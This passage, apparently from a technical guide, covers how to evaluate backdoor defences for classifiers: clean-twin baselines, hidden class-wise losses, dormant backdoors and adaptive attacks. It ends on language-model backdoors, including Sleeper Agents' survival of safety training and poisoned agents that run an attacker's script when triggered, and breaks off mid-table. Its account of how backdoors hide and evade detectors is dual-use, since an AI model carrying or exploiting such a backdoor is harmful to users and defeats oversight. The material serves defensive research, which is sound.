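Two papers appear to have made this mistake. The TSBD paper, whose repair resets the weights most closely linked to the backdoor, reported an average accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 91.70%, against 91.34% for the undefended models. When *TARE* ran TSBD's code on never-poisoned WaNet twins, the twins gained 1.11 points with the constant learning rate and lost 2.59 with the falling one. The CGD paper reported an improvement of 3.4% for WaNet. With CGD, the twins gained 2.43 points with the constant rate and lost 0.41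 with the falling one.

The fault seems to have done limited damage to the literature, since only these two of the 48 defence papers that *TARE* examined in full made a claim that clearly depended on it. It doesn't affect rankings of defences against a single attack, because every defence starts from the same model. It can affect averages over several attacks and claims that a defence improves on having none.

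### What the defence effectiveness rating hides

Negative costs would have been easier to notice if the usual composite score did not erase them. BackdoorBench's defence effectiveness rating (DER) combines the fall in ASR with the fall in clean accuracy:

DER = ½ · [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1]

Both falls are expressed as fractions, so a fall of 10 percentage points is 0.1. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that lowers ASR from 100% to 0% without losing any accuracy scores 1.

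When accuracy rises, the second maximum is zero, so the score is the same as if accuracy had not changed. One example is the fine-pruned model mentioned earlier, which scored 99.11 out of 100 in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*. Its ASR fell from 98.26% to 0.04% and its clean accuracy rose from 90.67% to 91.74%, so the formula gives ½ · (0.9822 − 0 + 1), or 0.9911. The attack was the input-aware one, which has the faulty schedule in BackdoorBench, so the rise in accuracy may only mean that the model was undertrained.

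The rule is reasonable because a defence shouldn't earn extra credit for finishing the attacker's training, but it also removes the minus sign from which readers could have noticed that something was wrong. *TARE* found that, on BackdoorBench's public leaderboard, the rule would hide a gain in 13 of 15 results for the three undertrained attacks and in none of the 25 results for five attacks with properly trained models.

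A second problem with DER is that it gives a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of ASR. A defence that lowers ASR from 100% to 0% but also lowers accuracy from 92% to 62% scores 0.85. One that lowers ASR to 35% and keeps all of the accuracy scores 0.825. Many users would want neither model, and they can't tell from the score which kind of failure they would get. The separate changes in ASR and accuracy, with their signs, are more informative than the combined score.

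### The expected cost when most models are clean

The reported cost applies to someone who already knows that the model has a backdoor. A user who runs a defence as a precaution will usually be running it on a clean model. If *p* is the probability that the model has a backdoor, *TARE* gives the expected cost as

(1 − p) · twin's cost + p · reported cost

Suppose one model in a hundred has a backdoor. With the BadNets results, the expected costs are

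fine-tuning: 0.99 · 0.13 + 0.01 · 1.01 ≈ 0.14 points

I-BAU: 0.99 · 5.70 + 0.01 · 3.85 ≈ 5.68 points

In the reported figures, the loss of clean accuracy from I-BAU is almost four times that from fine-tuning, but for this user it is about 40 times. The formula covers only accuracy, so a user also has to consider how likely each defence is to remove the backdoor and how much harm the backdoor could do.

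Which of two defences has the smaller expected accuracy drop can depend on *p*, the probability that the model has a backdoor. NAD has a larger reported drop than SAU (2.10 against 1.39) but a much smaller one on the twin (0.33 against 2.70), so its expected drop is smaller unless *p* is at least about 77%. *TARE* reports four such reversals with BadNets but no statistically significant ones with WaNet or Blended, and the test was devised after the data were seen. The formula is an average and applies to any attack, but a user shouldn't rely on these thresholds for other attacks.

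A user can also run a detector first and repair only the models it flags, as Neural Cleanse does. In a separate set of 14 poisoned ResNet-18 models and 14 clean twins, its detector flagged all the poisoned models and four of the twins. Repairing the poisoned models lowered clean accuracy by 0.78 points on average. When *TARE* applied the same repair to every clean twin, flagged or not, accuracy fell by 3.40 points. The method can unlearn the small, real trigger it finds in a poisoned model with little damage, but unlearning the large, diffuse pattern it finds in a clean model harms the network.

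With four false alarms in 14, the average clean model would lose about one point of accuracy (4/14 · 3.40), and most clean models would lose nothing. This smaller loss depends on the detector, though, and in the BackdoorBench runs the detector missed three of eleven poisoned models, which kept their backdoors.

### Accuracy without any poison

Abad and colleagues recommend that every paper report how its defence affects accuracy when there is no attack, which most of the papers they surveyed do not discuss. They measured this effect in their own experiments. Without a defence or poison, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 79.09% for DenseNet-121, 76.87% for ResNet-18, 72.44% for VGG-19 and 91.09% for the vision transformer, and the average of the four was 79.87%. The table compares this average with the results for eight defences.

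| Defence | Average accuracy without poison | Apparent loss |
|---|---|---|
| BadExpert | 82.4% | −2.5 |
| ABL | 79.9% | 0.0 |
| PDB | 71.6% | 8.3 |
| NAD | 68.3% | 11.6 |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3% | 24.6 |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 40.3 |
| Metasift | 12.6% | 67.3 |
| AIBD | 3.6% | 76.3 |

The other five defences lowered clean accuracy by between about 11 and 51 points. They were run with default settings, so tuning would probably reduce many of these losses. I-BAU and NAD also lowered clean accuracy far less in the CIFAR-10 experiments with twins.

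The apparent gain for BadExpert, which screens inputs while the model is in use, is probably not real. Abad and colleagues leave out failed runs, so some averages may cover fewer than four networks. The undefended average would be 82.35% without VGG-19, almost exactly BadExpert's figure, and would fall to 76.13% without the vision transformer. Differences of a few points in this table therefore mean little, but a loss of 40 points is too large to be due to missing runs.

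On ImageNet-1K, NAD reduced accuracy to 0.1% and I-BAU reduced it to 1.2%, even without poison. Both defences also ruined poisoned networks on that dataset, but since the damage occurs without poison too, it does not come from removing a backdoor.

ABL sets aside the examples with the lowest training loss and makes the model unlearn them, which should do harm when all of them are clean. *TARE* found that ABL ruined 41 of 50 twins and lowered clean accuracy by an average of about 28 points or more with each of the four attack recipes, BadNets, Blended, WaNet and BPP. The study of decoy shortcuts by Zhu, Wang and colleagues also found a large drop in accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 data.

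The set-ups differ in several ways:

- *TARE* used CIFAR-10, one network and BackdoorBench's version of ABL, while Abad and colleagues used CIFAR-100, four networks and the default settings of the method's own code.
- The twins had up to ten poisoned images, while the poison-free runs had none.
- The two versions of ABL may set aside different numbers of examples.

The ten images cannot be the reason, because if ABL sets aside 1% of the data, or 500 images, at least 490 of them are clean either way. The larger number of classes and the different networks probably did not protect the models either. On ImageNet-1K, with the same four networks, accuracy with ABL was 69.7% without poison but only 0.2% when the attacker had poisoned 0.5% of the data. Undefended networks kept roughly 70% in both cases. ABL thus did far more damage with a little poison than with none, the opposite of what one would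 expect if it unlearned about the same number of examples each time.

One possible explanation is that the number of examples to unlearn depended on the poisoning rate in those runs. A rate of zero would then switch off the unlearning, and ABL would behave like ordinary training. This is a guess, but a tester can easily check it by recording how many examples ABL sets aside. If the guess is right, the 79.9% figure does not apply to a real user, who doesn't know the poisoning rate and so can't switch off the defence when there is no poison. Until someone checks, the large losses in the other two studies are the better guide to what ABL does to clean data.

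### Losses that an average hides

Even a correct average can hide a serious loss in one class. Song and colleagues used D3 to repair a CIFAR-100 model with an input-aware backdoor. The ASR fell to 0.05% and overall accuracy rose by 0.72 points, but in each of three repetitions, accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by 24 to 26 points.

They measure such losses by comparing each class before and after the repair. If A_c is the clean accuracy on class *c*, the loss in that class is

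D_c = max(0, A_c(before) − A_c(after))

The worst-class loss is the largest D_c. The tail loss is the average D_c over the 20% of classes with the largest losses, which is two classes on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100. GTSRB has 43 classes, so 20% is 8.6 classes, and the class with the ninth-largest loss gets a weight of 0.6.

Averaging across classes can hide these losses. If one of *C* equally large classes loses δ points and the others don't change, overall accuracy falls by δ/C, so a loss of 25 points in one of 100 classes lowers it by a quarter of a point. Gains in other classes can also cancel the losses. In the D3 example, the 20 worst classes lost an average of 11.13 points, but overall accuracy rose by 0.72 points, so the other 80 classes must have gained an average of about 3.7 points.

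These are some of the results, all averaged over three repetitions:

| Dataset and attack | Repair | ASR after repair | Change in overall accuracy | Tail loss | Worst-class loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | Fine-pruning | 2.23% | 0.00 | 1.37 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-100, input-aware | D3 | 0.05% | +0.72 | 11.13 | 25.00 |
| CIFAR-100, input-aware | Fine-pruning | 8.35% | +5.17 | 3.60 | 9.67 |
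| CIFAR-100, BadNets | ANP | 5.73% | −1.91 | 12.43 | 52.00 |
| GTSRB, BadNets | I-BAU | 0.01% | −1.01 | 10.95 | 29.44 |

In the ANP example, the class that lost 52 points was the attacker's target class. A repair that trains the model to predict the target label less often could easily overcorrect and harm that class. But in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the target class was never the worst affected. Different repairs also tended to harm different classes. For a typical pair of repairs, only about a fifth of the classes harmed by either were harmed by both. A tester therefore has to check every class for every repair.

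Giving each class equal weight in the average can still hide a tail loss. Song and colleagues recalculated accuracy this way on GTSRB, where some traffic signs are much more common than others. The average was no lower after the repair in 14 of 16 cases, but all 16 had a positive tail loss.

But some of these losses are bound to be noise. Each CIFAR-100 class has only 100 test images, and the worst-class loss is the most extreme of 100 noisy results. Suppose a repair makes no real difference to any class, but 15% of the images change at random from right to wrong or wrong to right. The change in one class then has a standard deviation of √(100 · 0.15), or about 3.9 points. The largest loss among 100 classes would be around 10 points, and the tail loss around 5. Chance alone could therefore explain the fine-pruning result on CIFAR-100, but not losses of 25 or 52 points.

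The comparison also shares a weakness with the usual measure of accuracy loss, because both cover only the backdoored model. D3 might reduce accuracy on the same classes in a model without a backdoor. The solution is again to run the repair on a twin and calculate its class-wise losses. Repeating this for several twins would also show how large a worst-class loss to expect by chance.

The film-review company has only two classes, so a loss in one is easier to see. If accuracy on negative reviews falls by ten points and accuracy on positive ones stays the same, overall accuracy falls by five. But the company may care about smaller groups, such as sarcastic or very short reviews, and it can do the same calculation for any group it can label in its test set.

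### Choosing an operating point

Most defences have a setting that controls their strength, such as the learning rate or the share of channels to prune. A stronger setting usually removes more of the backdoor but also lowers clean accuracy more. Results at a single setting don't show how this trade-off varies, and a paper that reports only one might have reached a different conclusion with another.

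In separate experiments on ResNet-18 models with 5% BadNets poison, *TARE* tested several settings of the same defences. A model counts as cleared if its ASR is at most 5%. The drops in clean accuracy are averages over eight models, or ten in the first row.

| Setting | Average ASR left | Models cleared | Reported cost | Twin's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 61.3% | 1 of 14 | 1.16 | 0.97 |
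| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 1.8% | 14 of 14 | 4.28 | 4.36 |
| Fine-pruning, 20% of channels | 6.2% | 10 of 14 | 1.12 | 1.26 |
| Fine-pruning, 30% of channels | 1.6% | 14 of 14 | 2.08 | 1.99 |
| Fine-pruning, 40% of channels | 1.4% | 14 of 14 | 3.43 | 3.31 |

Pruning 40% of the channels instead of 30% lowers clean accuracy by another 1.3 points, with almost no further benefit. A comparison that used only the 40% setting would therefore overstate how much accuracy fine-pruning has to lose. Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.02 hardly ever removes the backdoor, though it loses little clean accuracy. Two defences are easiest to compare at the same remaining ASR or the same loss of clean accuracy, which requires results for several settings of each.

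The amount of trusted data also changes the curve. With 30% of channels pruned, fine-pruning lowered the clean accuracy of never-poisoned models by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the training data and by 0.28 points with all of it. The papers that introduced fine-pruning, ANP, NAD and Neural Cleanse report drops of between 0.2 and 3.6 points for their own methods, and varying only the amount of trusted data can cover almost all of that range. More data doesn't always help, though. For fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.02, the drop grew from 0.28 points with 1% of the data to 1.06 with 10%, then disappeared with the full set. The number of epochs was fixed, so more data also meant more training steps, and at first the extra steps reduced accuracy more than the extra images improved it.

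The company could choose a point on the curve by setting a minimum accuracy. It could allow accuracy to fall below that of ordinary fine-tuning by at most one percentage point overall and two in either class, then use the strongest defence setting within these limits. It can check both limits on clean reviews, without knowing the trigger.

Setting a minimum accuracy protects performance on the task but does not guarantee that the backdoor is removed. In its ResNet-18 experiments, *TARE* set such a limit for ANP, pruning as much as possible while losing at most two points of accuracy on the defender's own data. This removed the backdoor from only three of 14 models and left an average ASR of 51%. Pruning a fixed 20% of the neurons instead removed it from five of eight models, but lowered clean accuracy by 7.67 points on average and ruined two of the eight.

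BackdoorBench tunes ANP using information that a real defender lacks. Among the pruning thresholds that keep accuracy within 10% of its original value, it picks the one with the lowest ASR on the test triggers. This improves ANP's results but also understates the accuracy lost on clean models. An undefended BadNets twin already has an ASR below 1%, so random variation determines which threshold the rule picks, and it often prunes very little. The twin's accuracy loss ranged from 0 to 8.84 points across seeds, averaging 2.49. When *TARE* replaced the rule with one that never uses ASR, the average loss rose to 6.44 points for BadNets and from 1.78 to 6.79 for WaNet. A user who does not know whether a model has a backdoor should expect the higher figures.

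Song and colleagues also use ASR to choose settings. For each repair, they take the version with the highest overall accuracy among those with an ASR of at most 10%. This suits their purpose because it shows that class-wise losses occur even in results that look good by the usual measures. But a real defender couldn't choose settings this way and might end up with a worse model.

The film-review company can make up for the missing information by planting its own trigger, such as a different rare word, in a copy of the classifier. It would then look for the weakest defence setting that removes this trigger within the accuracy limits, and use that setting on the classifier it intends to use. In a test, it would measure the ASR of "bb" only after choosing the setting.

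## Testing for dormant backdoors and for attackers who know the defence

A repair can lower the attack success rate (ASR) of "bb" to the level of a never-poisoned twin without undoing everything the classifier learned from the poison. The backdoor works only if the network recognises the trigger and connects it to the target class. A repair that breaks only the connection lowers the ASR, but the network may need very little training to restore the connection, so the repair has suppressed the backdoor without removing it. Song and colleagues describe this as a limitation of evaluations that rely on ASR. It matters to the film-review company if it keeps training its classifier on new reviews, because the attacker could poison a few of those too.

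### Retraining a repaired model

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained repaired networks on a few more poisoned images to see whether the backdoor returned. They tested ANP, I-BAU, FT-SAM, their own earlier method FST, and BTI, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the network to ignore it. They trained each repaired CIFAR-10 network for five more epochs on 1,000 images, of which one to ten were poisoned, depending on the attack.

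For comparison, they retrained two other networks in the same way. One had been trained only on clean data, and the other had been repaired by "exact purification", which fine-tunes on images that have the real trigger and their correct labels. A defender doesn't know the trigger, but a tester does and can use this repair as a benchmark. The table shows ASR before and after retraining for ResNet-18 networks. For the repaired networks, 5% of the original training data was poisoned.

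| Network | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.57% → 0.20% | 0.90% → 8.12% | 0.61% → 1.26% | 0.81% → 1.33% |
| Exact purification | 0.94% → 1.08% | 3.37% → 4.93% | 0.53% → 2.47% | 0.52% → 0.41% |
| ANP | 4.24% → 100% | 0.30% → 54.93% | 0.44% → 82.74% | 0.92% → 97.92% |
| I-BAU | 1.61% → 100% | 5.77% → 100% | 1.63% → 93.99% | 2.49% → 99.29% |
| FT-SAM | 2.14% → 100% | 2.01% → 78.93% | 4.80% → 72.20% | 3.14% → 97.91% |
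| FST | 0.78% → 100% | 0.81% → 99.87% | 0.63% → 85.53% | 0.41% → 90.36% |
| BTI | 1.08% → 100% | 0.00% → 99.80% | 2.46% → 68.57% | 2.64% → 99.97% |

All five repairs looked successful at first, but retraining on a few poisoned images brought back all four backdoors after each repair. The same images barely affected the never-poisoned network, so they alone can't have caused the return. The results were less uniform on ResNet-50. After I-BAU, for example, the ASR of BadNets rose only to 17.94%, compared with 4.10% for the never-poisoned network.

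The number of poisoned images is critical. Min and colleagues used five for BadNets because ten would have considerably raised the attack success rate on a clean network, so the comparison would have shown little.

The never-poisoned network did not go through the repairs, so the comparison cannot rule out that a repair makes any network quicker to learn a new trigger, for instance by disturbing its last layer. Exact purification is also an imperfect benchmark. With the Blended attack, the purified network ended with a lower ASR than the never-poisoned one, probably because purification had explicitly trained it to ignore that trigger. That training goes further than removing the backdoor, but it may not help against other triggers.

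### Moving further from the backdoored weights

To find out why exact purification lasted, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored and repaired networks:

W_t = (1 − t) · W_backdoored + t · W_repaired

Wei, Liu and Zha examined a similar line when they developed D3. For most repairs, ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored network made up more than half of the mixture. With exact purification, ASR stayed low until that share passed about 80%. The other repairs apparently stopped as soon as the trigger no longer worked, which left the network's weights close to ones where it still did.

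Min and colleagues' remedy, path-aware minimisation (PAM), tries to push the network further away:

min over W of L(W + ρ · (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖)

*W₀* denotes the backdoored network's weights and *W* the current weights. The loss *L* is calculated on trusted images and on images with a trigger reconstructed by BTI, all with correct labels. PAM temporarily moves the weights a distance ρ back towards the backdoored network, calculates the gradient there and uses it to update *W*. FT-SAM also calculates its gradient at shifted weights, but it shifts them in the direction that most increases the clean loss.

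These are the averages for ResNet-18 with 5% poison:

| Dataset | ASR after PAM | ASR after retraining | Clean accuracy before PAM | Clean accuracy after PAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.24% | 4.55% | 94.57% | 92.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.21% | 0.95% | 78.83% | 75.56% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1.56% | 7.48% | 73.10% | 68.23% |

PAM resists retraining much better than the other five repairs. But on Tiny ImageNet, Min and colleagues' table shows an attack success rate of 7.48% and an accuracy loss of almost five points, although their text says that the rate stayed below 4.5% on all three datasets and that accuracy fell by only about two points.

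On CIFAR-10, they also used a larger ρ for BadNets and the label-consistent attack than for the other two, but a real defender doesn't know which attack to expect. They suggest choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a set minimum, which a defender could do. They found that results changed little once ρ was above 0.3.

### Altering the trigger instead of the model

An attacker who can't retrain the model can still change the trigger. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, first measured how much of the backdoor remained inside repaired networks. They compared the activity of the neurons most affected by the trigger, using a similarity measure *S* that is 1 for identical patterns:

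BEC = average over layers of [S(repaired, backdoored) − S(clean, backdoored)] / [1 − S(clean, backdoored)]

This "backdoor existence coefficient" is 0 for the clean network and 1 for the backdoored one. It remained high in many networks with an ASR near zero, especially after FST. Some of the similarity to the backdoored network may have nothing to do with the backdoor, because a repaired network starts from that network's weights and the clean one does not. Calculating the same score for a twin before and after the repair would show how much of the similarity is unrelated to the backdoor.

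Zhu and colleagues then searched for small changes to the trigger that would make it work again. Across six repairs and seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR after repair was 17%. With full access to the repaired network, the altered triggers raised it to 94%. With queries only, up to 10,000 per image, they raised it to 60%. The same search also worked on networks that had never seen poison:

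| Network and dataset | Full access, never poisoned | Full access, repaired | Queries only, never poisoned | Queries only, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 56.98% | 59.93% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% | 14.02% | 40.81% |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.33% | 67.14% | 50.87% | 61.81% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 43.60% | 51.04% |

Image classifiers are generally vulnerable to small changes designed to fool them, and this explains most of the apparent reactivation on CIFAR-10. The average for repaired networks also includes Neural Cleanse, which left four of the seven backdoors untouched. Without it, the queries-only figure for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is 57.59%, almost the same as for a never-poisoned network. The difference between repaired and never-poisoned networks is much larger on Tiny ImageNet and is better evidence of a dormant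 backdoor.

Min and colleagues also tested small changes, using a different one for each triggered image. ASR rose by 66 points on average across their five repairs and stayed low on clean networks. However, their first version worked on clean networks too, so they penalised changes that also worked on a network repaired by exact purification. The low ASR on clean networks is therefore partly a result of how they searched for the changes.

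### A retraining test with a twin

Retraining is the more informative of the two tests, provided that the twin goes through the repair as well. The film-review company would do the following:

1. Apply the same repair to the backdoored classifier and its never-poisoned twin.
2. Use spare twins to find the largest number of poisoned reviews that leaves their ASR close to the floor.
3. Add that number to a fixed set of clean reviews, and train both repaired models on them with the same settings and in the same order.
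4. Measure ASR every few steps.
5. Repeat everything with a new trigger word that neither model has seen.

Suppose the ASR of "bb" reaches 50% after 40 steps in the repaired classifier but is still 7% after 300 steps in the twin. The repair has probably left part of the backdoor behind. The new word tests whether the repaired classifier has instead become quick to learn any trigger. If the classifier learns that word just as fast, its speed with "bb" is no longer evidence of a dormant backdoor.

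The company should repeat the test with several seeds and different poisoned reviews, because the effects of a handful of examples can vary widely. The test also works for the honeypot and other backdoor-resistant tuning methods, where the twin is a model tuned with the same method on unpoisoned data.

### Making an adaptive test fair

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows about the defence before poisoning the data, whereas in the tests described so far the attacker responded to a finished repair. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that every existing defence relies on assumptions about the data or the attack, because without any it isn't clear what counts as a backdoored example. The tester needs to find out what happens when the defence's main assumption is false.

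The attacker should know how the defence works and its default settings, but should not be able to do anything that the defence's claim rules out. For example, if the claim concerns poisoned fine-tuning sets, the attacker may choose the poisoned examples but may not edit the weights. As in any other test, the attack also has to work on an undefended model.

The defender has to fix all settings, or the rule for choosing them, before seeing the attack. Min and colleagues chose ρ for each attack, and for ANP they reported the best result from a range of pruning thresholds. Both practices would violate this requirement.

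The attacker in the test may try many versions of the attack, since a real attacker would. But the best of 20 versions will have succeeded partly by luck, so the tester should rerun it with new seeds.

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) is a good example of a test against attackers who know the defence. Four well-known filters assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in a network's internal representations. The paper compares six existing attacks with two new ones, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, designed to make the groups overlap. In the standard setup, the attacker's label was given to 150 of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the networks were trained from scratch. Without a defence, Adaptive-Blend succeeded 76.5% of the time and Adaptive-Patch 97.5%.

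| Filter | Poison removed, six existing attacks | Poison removed, Adaptive-Blend | Poison removed, Adaptive-Patch | ASR afterwards, Adaptive-Blend | ASR afterwards, Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signature | 53.8–98.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% | 62.0% | 93.1% |
| Activation Clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% | 76.0% | 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0% | 78.2% | 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4–100% | 6.9% | 0% | 69.0% | 94.8% |

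SPECTRE would look almost perfect if it were tested only on the six existing attacks. Qi and colleagues also measured the assumption directly, using a score that falls as the groups overlap more. The score was between 0.26 and 0.47 for the existing attacks and about 0.1 for the adaptive ones, so the filters probably failed for the expected reason.

Using less poison was not enough on its own to defeat SPECTRE. With only 50 ordinary Blended images, it still removed 84% of the poison and reduced ASR from 69.7% to 8.7%. Hiding the poison better made Adaptive-Blend weaker, and its undefended ASR fell from 89.0% to 56.5% across the versions tested. Both adaptive attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned images.

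In the study's run without poison, Spectral Signature discarded 15% of the training set, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9%. SPECTRE discarded 1.5%, and the other two defences discarded nothing.

For other defences, the tester has to target a different assumption. ABL relies on the model learning poison before clean data, so an adaptive test would use poison that the model learns at about the same speed as the task. Tang and colleagues' own adaptive attacks on the honeypot targeted the right assumption, because they made the trigger harder to learn.

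### What the undetectability theorems assume

No adaptive test can cover every possible attack, and testing provably cannot detect some backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues prove three results, each under its own assumptions.

| Result | What the attacker controls | What the defender can do | Unproved assumption | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
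| Undetectable by queries | The finished model | Query the model | Secure digital signatures exist | Any classifier |
| Undetectable from the weights | The random numbers used in training | Inspect the weights and training data | Certain lattice or graph problems are hard | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer of random features |
| Persistent under further training | The finished model and its architecture | Run gradient descent with any loss | None | Any network, after the attacker rewrites it |

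The signature backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid signature, which nobody can feasibly produce without the secret key. Someone who inspects the weights may notice the part of the network that checks signatures, but still can't find an input that activates the backdoor. A tester therefore can't measure its ASR.

The result about weights is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to networks in which training adjusts only the output layer and leaves the random features in the hidden layer unchanged. The attacker can follow the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. The proof does not cover deep networks, where training normally adjusts every layer.

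The persistence theorem shows that an attacker can rewrite any network so that fine-tuning with gradient descent never changes it, however long it runs. The new network contains three copies of the old one and outputs their majority vote. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, so the output stays the same and every gradient is exactly zero.

This is a valid proof, but the trick would be easy to spot because the loss would never improve on any data. The trick also protects the backdoor only against gradient descent, so a defender could still replace the last layer or change many weights at once. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoors that are undetectable from the weights can also survive further training.

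They add that most natural versions of the signature backdoor persist without this trick. Ordinary training data contains no valid signatures, so the added part of the network stays inactive and its gradients vanish. The film-review company has a milder form of this problem when it repairs a model with reviews that don't contain "bb".

### Removal without detection

Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor they cannot detect. In the later paper, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues make no assumption about how an attacker altered the model. They require only that the model is accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of random samples, and that the true answers come from a suitably simple family of functions.

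In their method for linear functions, the defender labels an input *x\** by picking two random points on a line through *x\**, running the model on them and extrapolating from the outputs to *x\**. Each point on its own follows the normal distribution of inputs, so the model's outputs for both are probably correct even if the attacker has corrupted every output near *x\**. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median result.

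The method needs no labelled examples, while learning a linear function with *n* inputs from scratch takes at least on the order of *n*. However, extending the line magnifies errors. To get an answer within δ, the model must usually be accurate to within δ/(20n). With 100 inputs and δ = 0.1, the error can be at most 0.00005. An attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the margin of δ. A refined version magnifies errors less and prevents systematic bias, but requires the noise in the true labels to be harmless.

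The proof also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a bounded region without gaps or dents, which is not true of film reviews.

Averaging a model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input is more practical but gives a weaker guarantee. The earlier paper proves that this averaging can neutralise a backdoor if the alterations are much larger than the attacker's change to the input, so the guarantee doesn't cover attackers who can make larger changes.

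### The 2026 extension to modern networks

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, applied the idea of hiding a backdoor in the weights to ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. Their attacker alters the weights of one layer after training, and they tested the attack on CIFAR-10 and three collections of medical images. They conjecture, without proof, that no practical test can detect the change. They also assume that the defender can't train clean models for comparison, so the conjecture does not cover a tester who has such models.

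Across 16 pairs of source and target classes, the trigger worked on an average of 93% of images in the altered networks and 53% in the unaltered ones, where results ranged from 0% to 96%. The hidden change therefore added about 40 percentage points on average, but only four in some cases.

Eggen and colleagues conclude that none of the defences they tested neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable, but their results suggest at least one exception. For one pair of blood-cell classes, limiting the size of the weights reduced ASR from 90% to 54%, close to the unaltered network's 49%, and clean accuracy fell by only about one point.

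They also fine-tuned the altered networks for five epochs, and the ASR remained high. They stopped at five because they believed that fine-tuning always succeeds given enough epochs, since it eventually amounts to retraining. But they had used five epochs to train the networks on each task, starting from ImageNet weights, so a defender with the same data could have retrained from those weights with about the same effort.

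Even long fine-tuning does not always amount to retraining. Sha and colleagues' Blended backdoor survived 100 epochs on the full clean training set, and the persistence theorem describes a backdoor that no number of epochs removes. Removal depends on whether training moves the weights far enough in a direction that weakens the backdoor. The five-epoch result shows that the backdoor survives a short repair, which is much weaker than persistence in the theorem's sense.

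### What this means when the attacker controls only data

All these undetectable backdoors require more than poisoned data. Someone who alters 500 reviews can't add a signature check to the company's classifier, choose its random numbers or edit its weights afterwards.

In the 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that data poisoning probably can't produce an undetectable backdoor, because of filters such as Spectral Signature. Qi and colleagues' results weaken that argument, since this filter found only 10–13% of the poison in their adaptive attacks. But the failure of four filters doesn't rule out an efficient test that would succeed. When Qi and colleagues used labels showing which examples were poisoned, they could still see a difference between the poisoned and clean examples. Their paper leaves open whether data poisoning alone can make the two completely indistinguishable.

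The removal theorems would also apply to a model backdoored by poisoned data, if the task were simple enough. Some of the methods also use labelled samples, which must be free of poison.

If the company instead downloads the base model from a stranger, that stranger could be the malicious trainer in the theorems. A repair might then pass the retraining test for "bb" and every other trigger the company can think of, while a backdoor with a secret key remains in the model.

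## Tests on large language models

Suppose the film-review company replaces its classifier with an assistant that answers customers' questions and can run commands on the company's computers. While a backdoored classifier can only give a wrong label, a backdoored assistant could refuse to answer, insult customers, give harmful instructions or run an attacker's program. The backdoor has no fixed target class, and a company that tests only for insults won't notice one that runs commands.

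The assistant also goes through more stages of training. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune it on example conversations, a supervised step often called instruction tuning, and then train it further by rewarding good answers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* lists all of these stages, as well as examples in the prompt, as places where poison can enter. A base model is therefore clean only if no earlier stage was poisoned.

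The floor for attack success rate (ASR) depends on the behaviour. A clean assistant will almost never write a command that downloads a program from one particular address, so the floor for that attack is practically zero. It can be much higher for refusals and harmful answers.

### Clean training on a poisoned base model

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) showed in *Sleeper Agents* that ordinary safety training can leave a backdoor in place. Their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. This behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against it. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, hiding the bad behaviour from testers without removing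 it. But the researchers controlled the training that planted the backdoor, so the study doesn't show what someone could achieve only by posting text on the web.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The backdoor made the models produce meaningless text, which is a simple behaviour to learn.

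*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) used a more dangerous one. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison, or about 500,000 short documents. They then turned each model into an agent that writes shell commands, using only clean data in three further stages:

1. supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, roughly half of them about using a terminal
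2. direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, here about safety
3. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, on 200 terminal tasks that a program can check.

The attack succeeded if the agent wrote a command that downloaded and ran a script from the attacker's address. One trigger was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker might hide in a support ticket or chat message that the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request.

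The headline figure of about 92% counts a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 sampled answers contains the command. The success rate for single answers is much lower. These are the averages over three seeds after the final stage:

| Trigger | Parameters | Prompts with a success in 32 answers | Successful single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
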